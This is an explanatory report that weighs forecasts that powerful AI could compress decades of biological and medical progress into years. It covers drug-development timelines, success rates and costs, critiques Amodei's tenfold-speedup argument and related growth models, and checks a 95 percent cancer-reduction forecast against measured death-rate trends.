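# How powerful AI could improve biology and physical health, and how fast

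## How a new medicine is made and what "faster" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) could improve physical health by speeding up research on new medicines, vaccines and tests, and by helping doctors and patients make better use of existing ones. Researchers already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, design drug molecules and find suitable patients for trials. People who follow the field disagree mainly about how fast progress will be. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that far stronger AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten. Sceptics expect a much smaller speedup because experiments are slow, data are scarce and trials in people take time. The durations and failure rates of drug development have been measured, and knowing them helps in judging these arguments.

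### One drug, from idea to patient

Most drugs work by acting on one particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the target. A drug programme begins with the choice of a target, which can take years. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, describes a case from her own laboratory. One large family had suffered kidney failure and early death for generations. The cause was a single wrong letter in their DNA, which makes their cells produce a malformed protein that piles up until the cells die. Even with the mutation known, it was unclear what a drug should act on. After more than five years of experiments, the team found that a second molecule, a "cargo receptor", was trapping the toxic protein inside the cell, and that a drug acting on this receptor might send the protein to the cell's waste disposal system instead.

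The team then searched for a molecule. An early compound worked poorly and looked as if it might harm brain cells. By then AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, was available, and the team used it to see how the receptor's atoms were arranged and design a compound to fit a pocket in it. Greka describes this step as unusually quick. The new compound cleared the protein from human cells and mice, and the team is now preparing it for trials in patients.

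Work in cells and animals makes up the preclinical stage. Regulators have traditionally wanted evidence from several animal species that a compound is both safe and useful before anyone gives it to a person. Animals are an imperfect guide: Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, cite one estimate that animal tests pick up only 19 percent of serious side effects in people. (Several of these authors belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it. They disclose this, and they registered their method in advance.)

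Trials in people come in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose. Phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug works against the disease, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in larger groups and how it compares with existing treatments. A phase often contains several trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports an average of 1.7 trials in Phase 1, 2.0 in Phase 2 and 2.8 in Phase 3 for each programme, meaning one drug tested against one disease. The company then sends its results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. Studies continue after approval, mostly to look for slow or rare side effects.

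### How many drugs get through, how long they take and what they cost

The share of drugs entering human trials that win approval is usually put at 10 to 13 percent. Wong and colleagues, who traced 21,143 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015, found 13.8 percent. An industry count of 7,455 programmes at 1,103 companies from 2006 to 2015 found 9.6 percent. Most of the gap comes from Phase 2, which 58.3 percent of programmes passed in the first count and 30.7 percent in the second. Wong and colleagues suspect that their way of counting explains this difference. When a drug appears in Phase 1 and again in Phase 3 with no record in between, they assume that it passed a Phase 2 trial missing from the database. Their records give an approval rate of 6.9 percent under the older method of counting, and 21.6 percent if one counts only the main disease for which a company is developing each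 drug.

Later figures fall inside that spread. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) quotes a success rate of 7.9 percent from an industry data set for 2011 to 2020. Filipova and colleagues, who pooled 25 studies reaching back to 1963, found that average failure rates ranged from about 80 percent in the 1980s to 91 percent in the 2010s. One in ten is therefore a fair round number, though reasonable counting rules can give anything from 7 to 14 percent. Success also varies widely by type of programme. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4 percent of cancer programmes reached approval, compared with 33.4 percent of infectious-disease vaccine programmes.

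Durations have a similar problem. The table shows the two counts of success alongside two measures of time: the median length of a single trial, from Wong and colleagues, and the typical time a successful drug spent in each stage between 2011 and 2020, from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Median length of one trial, 2000–2015 | Time in stage, 2011–2020 | Pass rate, Wong and colleagues | Pass rate, industry count |
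|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 58.3% | 30.7% |
| Phase 3 (pass means approval) | 3.8 years | 3.3 years | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Review by the regulator | – | 1.3 years | in the row above | in the row above |
| Start of trials to approval | – | 10.5 years | 13.8% | 9.6% |

The industry phase rates multiply to the industry overall rate. The other set multiplies to about 23 percent, not its overall rate of 13.8 percent, because each phase rate leaves out only the programmes still under way in that phase, while the overall rate leaves out every unfinished programme. The industry column is safer for calculations about the pipeline.

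Other estimates of the time in human trials run a little shorter, with medians of about eight years, but the time has risen recently. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs trials for drug makers, puts the median for the whole clinical stage at ten years in 2025. This equals the longest of the past decade (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Patients do not take the drug for all of that time, because companies spend months recruiting them and there are gaps between trials. Those gaps added up to about 17 months of a typical programme, according to Drug Store News, before rising by another three months in 2025. The FDA's own review time, however, has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI.

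OpenAI puts the full path to a new drug at 12 to 15 years. Trials typically take eight of those, which leaves perhaps four to seven years for research before the first human dose. The familiar "10 to 15 years" is therefore right, with most drugs in the upper half of the range, but it leaves out the earlier research that each drug builds on. *Timelines of translational science* counted from the start of that research and found a median of 36 years to a first approval, with human trials taking up only the last eight or so.

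Cost estimates differ by more than a factor of four. The lowest, for cancer drugs approved in the decade to 2015, is $648 million per drug. A study of drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018 found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion, but only 63 of the 355 drugs had public accounts, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. Confidential data from ten large companies gave about $2.8 billion. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* suggests that this estimate is higher because the large companies had higher trial costs and the study assumed lower pass rates. Filipova and colleagues cite figures that put failed drugs at roughly three quarters of research spending. *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning* gives an earlier version of the ten-company estimate, $2.56 billion, of which $1.4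 billion was actual spending. The rest, about 45 percent, was the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

### Eroom's law

Drug researchers' tools improved in every decade after the Second World War, but they got fewer drugs for their money. Scannell and Bosley report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelt backwards, after Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. OpenAI puts the total fall at about 80-fold, over a period in which DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold.

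Scannell and Bosley doubt the popular explanation for this fall in efficiency, that earlier generations picked the low-hanging fruit. They argue that people who say this seldom define the fruit, tend to forget how hard the old discoveries were, and risk circular reasoning, because the main evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is the fall in efficiency itself. A related idea is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with every good old one, so an undiscovered drug loses value as good drugs accumulate, even if it is no harder to discover. Regulation may also have contributed, because American law has required proof since 1962 that new drugs are effective as well as safe, though strict rules might also push companies to choose their candidates more carefully. OpenAI adds the growing burden of knowledge, which forces scientists into ever narrower specialities.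 Scannell and Bosley point to predictive validity, meaning how well laboratory results predict results in people, and suspect that the field has used up or abandoned many of its best models.

It is less clear whether the decline has continued since 2010. OpenAI writes about it in the present tense, but the 80-fold figure comes from the original work on the law. If the halving had continued, a research dollar in 2025 would buy less than a third of the drugs it bought in 2010. Wong and colleagues estimate that the overall pass rate fell from 11.2 percent in 2005 to 5.2 percent in 2013 and then recovered. Launches of new substances worldwide rose from 69 in 2023 to 79 in 2025, and according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), research funding was lower in 2025 than in 2024. This is weak evidence, because research money pays for drugs that launch much later and 30 of the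 79 launched only in China. The same report describes recent productivity gains as not sustained, while Applied Clinical Trials (2026) interprets it as showing an improvement in 2025 with strong late-stage results. None of these figures measures drugs per dollar, but together they look more like a plateau than a continued decline, so the nine-year halving is best treated as a fact about 1950 to 2010.

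### Delay and throughput

"Faster" can mean that each discovery takes less time to become a treatment in use (a shorter delay) or that more treatments come out each year (a higher throughput).

Suppose companies start 100 drug programmes a year, each takes ten years, and one in ten succeeds. Patients then get ten new medicines a year. If AI raises the number of equally good programmes to 1,000 a year and the trials don't change, throughput rises tenfold, to 100 medicines a year. But the first of the extra medicines arrives ten years after the change, and until then patients still get ten a year.

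AI could instead leave the number of programmes at 100 but cut each one from ten years to five. Medicines from the faster programmes would begin to arrive in year five, while the older, slower programmes were still finishing, so patients would get 20 new medicines a year for five years. The rate would then return to its original ten a year, but patients would continue to get each new medicine five years sooner and would have 50 more medicines at any time than they would otherwise have had.

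Better drug candidates increase throughput. If one programme in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the number of new medicines per year would double, but only after ten years. A forecast of "ten times the progress" can therefore be true of throughput even if trials still take a decade. Delay matters most where researchers must learn from one trial before they can design the next, because a ten-year delay allows only one round of learning per decade, however many projects run in parallel. Amodei accepts that some delay is unavoidable and bases much of his case on running projects in parallel.

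### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei's forecast counts time from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It can work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks, and the computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Many people doubt that such a system will come soon, and some doubt that it will come at all. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, thought it possible within one to two years.

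AlphaFold is a long way from the powerful AI Amodei describes. It predicts only what shape a protein takes, and Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. In Greka's kidney project, it shortened the design of the compound but did not help with the five years of work it took to find the right protein. A powerful AI would take on that search as well, by reading the literature, proposing experiments, instructing the technicians or robots who run them, and revising its ideas when the results came in. How much time it could save depends on how much of those five years the team spent working out what to try rather than waiting for cells and animals.

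## The argument for a century of progress in ten years

Amodei bases his forecast on the difference between time spent thinking and time spent waiting for experiments. Economists speak of the returns to labour or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies the same idea to thinking, using "returns to intelligence" to mean how much faster a task gets done when someone applies more or better thought to it and everything else stays the same. He describes his October 2024 essay as a set of educated guesses from someone who used to work in biology, and he hoped that specialists would write a better version.

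### What more thinking cannot speed up

Amodei rejects the idea that an AI smarter than any human would transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that a smarter AI would add very little. He takes this pessimism seriously and notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised it, though he doubts that they fully hold it.

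Amodei starts his own argument with five limits on what intelligence can do. Events in the outside world take time, and many experiments have to be done in sequence because each uses the result of the last. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superhuman physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are hard to predict. When three bodies pull on one another by gravity, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. People impose limits through laws, habits and fears, which he thinks have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are the only kind of limit that can't be overcome.

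Amodei sees slow experiments, poor data and complexity as the main obstacles in biology, and he considers all three related. Human rules become an obstacle later, during clinical trials. The data are limited more by quality than by quantity. Even the large sets of protein measurements Amodei once collected left out which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it had been and what stage of its cycle the cell had reached.

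Most of these limits can loosen. An AI can't make a mouse live faster, but it might develop a test on cells that makes the mouse unnecessary, or an instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less over time. He doesn't estimate how long any of these workarounds would take, which is a gap in the argument. Researchers have to validate a new laboratory test before they can rely on it, and if that took fifteen years rather than two, it wouldn't fit inside his decade.

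### The virtual biologist

Many biologists have heard large promises about computing before. Amodei concedes that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did well but didn't transform the field. The usual explanation is that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality.

He replies that this objection applies to AI that only analyzes data. By powerful AI, he means a system that would do everything a biologist does, including inventing new ways of measuring and directing experiments much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. If the existing data were too poor, it could get better data.

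The reply works only for AI that can do the whole job. Anthropic offered laboratories something more modest in early 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool, the company's head of life sciences partnerships, cited Amodei's essay as an inspiration, but the AI agents were taking on analysis, annotation and coordination. That work can add years to a project, so speeding it up is useful, but most of it is the kind of help that the sceptical biologists already expected from AI.

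### One great discovery a year

Amodei's next premise is that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that these discoveries are mostly tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR (a technique for editing genes in living organisms), cheap genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. He also counts a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He believes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from discoveries like these.

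He then claims that these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if biology had many more talented and creative researchers, for three reasons. First, a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. If long, blind searching were the limit, the discoveries would be spread across more people. Second, many of them could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general gene editor. Third, many successes began as cheap projects or afterthoughts, so money can't be the main factor.

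Amodei's count of major discoveries is imprecise. He gives no rule for what qualifies, and two sentences after proposing one discovery a year, he credits "a few discoveries per decade" with the bulk of biological understanding, which is perhaps a third as many. His examples also range from germ theory, a nineteenth-century idea, to vaccines from the 2020s. This has little effect on the forecast, because a tenfold increase doesn't depend on the starting number. The share of progress that comes from these discoveries matters more. If they account for half of progress and come ten times as fast while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, near the bottom of his range, and five years would bring 27.5.

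To get the full tenfold speedup, follow-up work has to speed up as well, and there can be a lot of it. Amodei notes that researchers have kept improving CRISPR so that it reaches particular cell types and avoids editing the wrong gene, and that patients can't safely receive it without those improvements. In his scenario AI biologists do this work too, which is a fair answer, although many of the slow experiments are in follow-up work. The history of sequencing is also a problem for his argument, because sequencing improved enormously during the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending that Eroom's law describes. That ratio measures industrial efficiency rather than knowledge, but if medicine mostly followed from better tools, we would expect it to reflect some of the improvement.

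If biologists in the 1980s had everything they needed and simply missed the idea, an AI that had read all of biology and was better at connecting its parts might have saved most of CRISPR's 25-year delay. But perhaps they had found only an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, and couldn't work out its purpose until sequencing tools let them compare the genomes of many bacteria. Amodei's dates slightly favour the second explanation, since he places the collapse in the cost of sequencing in the last couple of decades, about when the 25 years ended. The overlap isn't proof, and both factors probably played a part. Working out how much of the delay an AI could have removed would take a detailed, year-by-year history of the discovery.

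Amodei's other example of a late discovery is mRNA vaccines, which he says the scientific community was slow to support. This is evidence of a different problem, because the inventor had the idea but lacked backing. A cleverer researcher might have met the same refusals. AI could help, though, if it judged proposals better than a committee or made the early experiments cheap enough to run without a committee's approval.

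The point about cheap projects is flawed because, as in many studies of success, the list includes only successes. Imagine that funders back 1,000 small projects and ten huge ones, and that five of the small ones and two of the huge ones lead to great discoveries. Five of the seven projects on the list would then be small, although a huge project was 40 times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the essay. If small projects succeed this rarely, AI can still help by running more of them, but each one requires laboratory work.

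Amodei's best evidence that discovery isn't mostly luck is that some scientists make several major discoveries, which would be unlikely by chance. But a famous discovery also brings a scientist money, equipment and the best students, all of which make another more likely. He gives no figures that separate talent from these advantages. Good judgement about what to try is probably scarce in biology, and more of it would probably help a lot. The essay gives much weaker support for the claim that progress would be ten times faster.

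### Why ten times and not a hundred

Research at ten times the usual rate for five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. This requires researchers to pursue many discoveries at once. Amodei accepts that some discoveries depend on others, but he thinks many, perhaps most, are independent and that hundreds are waiting to be made. Some on his list are linked, since editing a gene sensibly requires knowing its sequence, but better microscopes and reprogrammed immune cells could clearly advance at the same time.

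He is sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, yet open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. Both would mean a speedup of a hundredfold or more, but the longer period leaves time for experiments that must be done in sequence. Suppose a line of research needs four rounds of animal experiments, each designed from the last, and each round takes six months. The line takes two years even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. A thousand such lines could run in parallel and finish in the same two years. A decade has room for several generations of such work, each building on the last, but a year is too short for even one. AI could also reduce the number of rounds by designing more informative experiments. He expects human trials to shorten too, to around a year for drugs that work very well.

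A thousand lines of research would also need enough animals, equipment and lab workers to carry them out, and Amodei doesn't estimate how many laboratories his scenario would require. With only today's laboratories, ten million virtual biologists would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complained that he seems to assume a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and gives no argument that AI progress would stop there. Amodei does expect powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he thinks this will matter less than one might imagine, because cells, data and institutions would by then be limiting the speed of progress. If he is right about these limits, an AI far beyond Nobel level would not speed up biology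 much more than one just above it.

### A second route, from research effort

Many more researchers may not produce many more discoveries. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about twentyfold while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly constant, according to work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, include this in their calculations and still arrive at a century of progress in a decade. Their argument depends on how fast the supply of thinking is growing and how much of it a century of progress would take, not on claims about CRISPR or about who makes discoveries.

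Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that, each year, the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing about 4.5-fold, better methods were tripling what each unit of it achieved, and the computing power for running finished models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these estimates imply that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, or 600 times as fast as human research effort. This growth would change total research effort once AI did as much research-relevant thinking as all human researchers combined, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner.

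For the amount of effort needed, they take a formula from growth economics:

$$g = \alpha S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work. The −2.4 means that every advance makes the next one harder to find. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is ten. Effort must then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which compounds to another 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is a little over 600-fold.

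The forecast supply of research effort far exceeds this. Even in the conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches the human total, it grows fivefold every year. That is about a ten-million-fold increase in ten years, enough by the formula for over 300 years of progress.

Research also takes equipment and physical work. If these make up 30 percent of research effort and don't grow at all, their method puts the required increase at around 7,000-fold, and they allow for 10,000-fold to be safe. The increase they forecast is still a thousand times larger. But that margin depends on their formula's assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. A footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell describes a less favorable case, in which AI researchers first take the work that can run in parallel, leaving less of it for each researcher added. Ten million times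 the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that at this point "the case no longer seems clear". The forecast may therefore fail if they are even moderately wrong about how useful the last million researchers are, though it can withstand a very large error in the amount of AI effort.

The argument supports less progress in medicine than the headline suggests, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are forecasting the average pace of all technology. They say the world could see a century of progress in a decade with no progress at all in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They expect progress to be less explosive in drug development. They still expect slow fields to gain a good deal, because AI could reuse old data, simulate how drugs move through the body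 and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the best experiments. They give no number for any of these fields.

AlphaFold shows how uneven the gains can be. By one estimate, it predicted in one year protein structures that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce, though its predictions leave out details that matter for how drugs work. In Greka's project, this gain shortened only one step. The case for a century of *medical* progress therefore still depends on Amodei's claims about biology.

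### Hassabis and the end of disease

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has made a more sweeping forecast. Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past* reports that he has spoken of a possible "end of disease", or cures for all diseases, within the next decade. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* adds his prediction that AI could compress a decade of pharmaceutical research into weeks. Both outlets paraphrase him, and both give DeepMind's AlphaFold and its 200 million protein structures as his example.

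Making a decade of progress in five weeks would be about a hundredfold speedup, well beyond what Amodei thinks likely. Designing a molecule on a computer could speed up that much, but the whole path to a medicine can't while a typical Phase 1 trial alone takes over a year and a half.

Isomorphic Labs, which split off from DeepMind in 2021, is trying to achieve the forecast progress in drug development. Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*, reported that in July 2025 its president, Colin Murdoch, described the hope of naming a disease, clicking a button and getting a drug design. He also wanted designs so reliable that researchers could be certain they would work in people. That reliability would increase the number of new medicines more than fast design would, because about nine in ten drugs entering trials now fail. Isomorphic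 had not yet begun a human trial when he spoke. In November 2026, Aliza Apple, who runs a unit at the drug company Eli Lilly that shares its AI models with smaller firms, told reporters that talk of curing all disease overstates what the technology can do and that "it would be great for them to cure one", according to the broadcaster CNA.

### What Amodei has said since 2024

Amodei has kept the tenfold figure for two years, but he attaches different conditions to it for different audiences. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he repeated the essay's suggestion that human lifespans could double. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he also named two hurdles, the physical world and human bureaucracy, with drug trials as an example. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled his hopes for biology as part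 of a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers of AI.

The ten years start when powerful AI arrives. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview, Patel summarised Amodei as expecting it in just a few years. On that timeline, Amodei was forecasting a century of progress by some point in the 2030s.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, has sometimes gone further than his essay. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, spoke at an industry conference that year about the aim of making the entire research and development timeline ten times shorter. For a single drug, that would cut 12 to 15 years to about 15 months. Amodei's original argument does not require individual drugs to be developed that quickly, because it relies on running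 many projects in parallel.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, Dario Amodei told the medical news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. In August he repeated the tenfold forecast on X and said he expected early signs of progress in the coming months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. His father had died of hepatitis C a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95 percent of patients. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Amodei dismissed the promise of an AI cure for cancer as "more a cliché" than an inspiration, and thought most people find it deceptive.

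A month later he published an essay urging a slowdown in AI development. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* quotes him as saying that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", while "building it too fast is reckless". Slower development would also delay the start of the decade of rapid medical progress he predicts.

When Anthropic went public, he made a bolder claim than in the 2024 essay. In a video released on 10 November to pitch the company's shares to investors, he said that if things were done right, cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, he thought. In the essay, the timeline started only once powerful AI arrived, some rare cancers were likely to persist, and existing damage from Alzheimer's might prove very hard to reverse.

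Kalinic collected several of the early replies. Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought the outcome would be amazing but was unlikely, because most of biology remains unmapped and proof in randomised human trials takes longest. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's experience is good evidence about the tools companies sell today, but weaker evidence about an AI that could run a whole research programme, which is what the original forecast assumed. It does count against the investor video if Amodei meant that the decade starts now.

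By 19 November, the day of the listing, Amodei's wording had moved back towards the essay's. He said that "sufficiently powerful AI", working alongside people, could fit a hundred years of advances in science and medicine into ten, but cautioned that results were still early and that trials take time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

Drug companies' figures from the same week suggest how far there is to go. Novartis told reporters that the average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, CNA reports. Sanofi's head of computational research expected AI to cut early discovery times by 20 to 25 percent within two years and perhaps by half within five. Novo Nordisk claimed the largest speedup, with three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead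 of about eight, and four weeks per round instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, this one step of the work would take 12 weeks instead of about 64, making it roughly five times faster. These are all the companies' own claims, and they cover only the stages before human trials.

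## What is predicted for cancer, infections and other diseases

Amodei's essay also breaks the forecast down by disease. He warns that his list isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Readers can still test it, because his overall forecast implies that each entry should roughly match where the disease would stand after another 50 to 100 years of progress at the usual pace. Some entries do. For other diseases, progress has been too slow to get there, has stalled or has reversed, so the forecast depends on AI finding something that decades of research have missed.

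### Infections

Medicine has its best record against infections. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, and Amodei thinks another century of such advances would bring reliable ways to prevent and treat nearly all natural infections, which presumably leaves out those caused by engineered germs. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that in 2023 tuberculosis still killed about 1.25 million people, HIV about 630,000 and malaria about 600,000.

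His main reason for optimism is the mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for a harmless piece of a germ. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers can aim the vaccine at a new germ by changing the instructions and keeping most of the rest. This helped COVID vaccines get approved in nine months.

AI could help choose which piece of each germ to put in a vaccine, and for the hardest infections this choice is the hard part. People usually recover from COVID, so the vaccine only had to prompt a response that the body can already produce. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and the virus mutates so fast that antibodies against an old version often miss the new one. Koff (2019), who has spent decades trying to develop an HIV vaccine, called the goal elusive. He expected AI to be the key to the underlying problem of how the immune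 system prevents and controls disease. But an AI that relied only on existing studies might not get far, because so few people's immune systems have cleared the virus.

Vaccines also need governments and companies to back them. According to BioSpace's *ASCO*, a report from a 2026 cancer conference, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled more than 20 government-funded mRNA vaccine contracts in August 2025, and Moderna, a leading maker of these vaccines, dropped three candidates that November. Amodei writes that whether infections disappear everywhere or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality.

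### Cancer deaths and the 95 percent forecast

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), projects about 2.1 million new cancer cases and 626,140 cancer deaths in the United States in 2026. Worldwide, cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week, or nearly ten million a year, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

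Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2 percent a year for the last few decades, a pace that would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. He suggests that deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more.

His own figure of a 2 percent annual fall in the death rate is too low to support his prediction. At that pace, the share left after *n* years is 0.98 to the power of *n*, so the rate would fall by 64 percent after 50 years and 87 percent after 100. A 95 percent fall would take about 148 years. At 2026 numbers, an 87 percent fall would leave 83,000 American deaths a year, while a 95 percent fall would leave 31,000.

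The measured decline is also slower than 2 percent a year. The US cancer death rate fell by 34 percent between its peak in 1991 and 2023, according to American Cancer Society findings on OncoDaily, a cancer news site. That is 1.3 percent a year. *Burden and temporal trends of non-communicable diseases from 1990 to 2021* reports that the worldwide rate fell by 21 percent over those 31 years, or 0.8 percent a year. Deaths from some cancers have fallen much faster. Among American men, lung cancer deaths fell by 4.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. The table extends each of these rates into the future.

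| Death rate | Yearly fall | Fall after 50 years | Fall after 100 years | Years to a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancer, Amodei's figure | 2.0% | 64% | 87% | 148 |
| All cancer, United States, 1991–2023 | 1.3% | 48% | 73% | about 230 |
| All cancer, worldwide, 1990–2021 | 0.8% | 32% | 54% | about 385 |
| Lung cancer, American men, 2012–2024 | 4.4% | 89% | 99% | 67 |

At the US rate, cutting the death rate by 95 percent would take about 230 years, more than twice as many years of progress as Amodei forecasts for biology as a whole. To do it within ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26 percent every year.

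The lung cancer figure shows that cancer deaths can fall quickly, but much of that decline had little to do with laboratory research. Smoking causes about 87 percent of lung cancers in American men, and the share of Americans who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. Siegel and colleagues credit the overall decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. AI that sped up research would speed up improvements in treatment and perhaps in detection. It might do little to reduce smoking, which will still account for about 29 percent of US cancer deaths in 2026.

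Survival figures are a better measure of what treatment and early detection have achieved. Five-year relative survival compares the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis with the share among similar people in the general population. In the United States, it has risen since the mid-1990s from 32 to 62 percent for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 17 to 35 percent for all cancers that had already spread to distant organs at diagnosis. For lung cancer that had spread this far, it rose only from 2 to 10 percent. Speeding up this progress would save many lives but leave the deadliest cancers far from cured.

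Amodei's forecast for new cancer cases has even less support, because there is no falling trend to speed up. Among American men the rate of new cases has been stable at about 500 per 100,000 since 2014, and among women it has risen gradually since 1978, to 445 per 100,000 in 2022. Breast cancer cases have been rising by about 1 percent a year, which Siegel and colleagues largely attribute to women having fewer children and to more obesity. The count also depends on how much testing doctors do. In the early 1990s a new blood test for prostate cancer produced a surge of diagnoses in men without symptoms.

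Among adults under 50, some death rates are rising too. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* forecasts that deaths from bowel cancer among British men aged 25 to 49 will be 27 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019–2021, although their overall cancer death rate is falling. A 95 percent cut in new cases therefore needs a new kind of prevention. Amodei suggests a very selective drug that would kill a cancer at its earliest stage. Doctors would have to find tumours far earlier than they do now or give the drug to people who seem healthy, who should accept only very small risks from it.

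### What would count as a cure

When a child is born with a disease caused by one wrong letter in a gene, that error is in all the child's cells and doesn't change, so correcting it in enough cells fixes the cause. Cancer is a harder target because the name covers more than 200 diseases and each tumour keeps changing after it appears.

A clear scan doesn't prove that a cancer is cured. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells, and one in a million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all the others and the scan looks clear, but 1,000 cells survive. After 20 doublings there are a billion cells again, and the drug works on none of them. Doctors therefore speak of remission and count how many patients are alive after five years, a convenient cut-off that doesn't show they are cured. Earlier diagnosis also raises this figure, even if patients die no later, because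 survival is counted from diagnosis. Death rates don't have this flaw, so they are a better test of the forecast.

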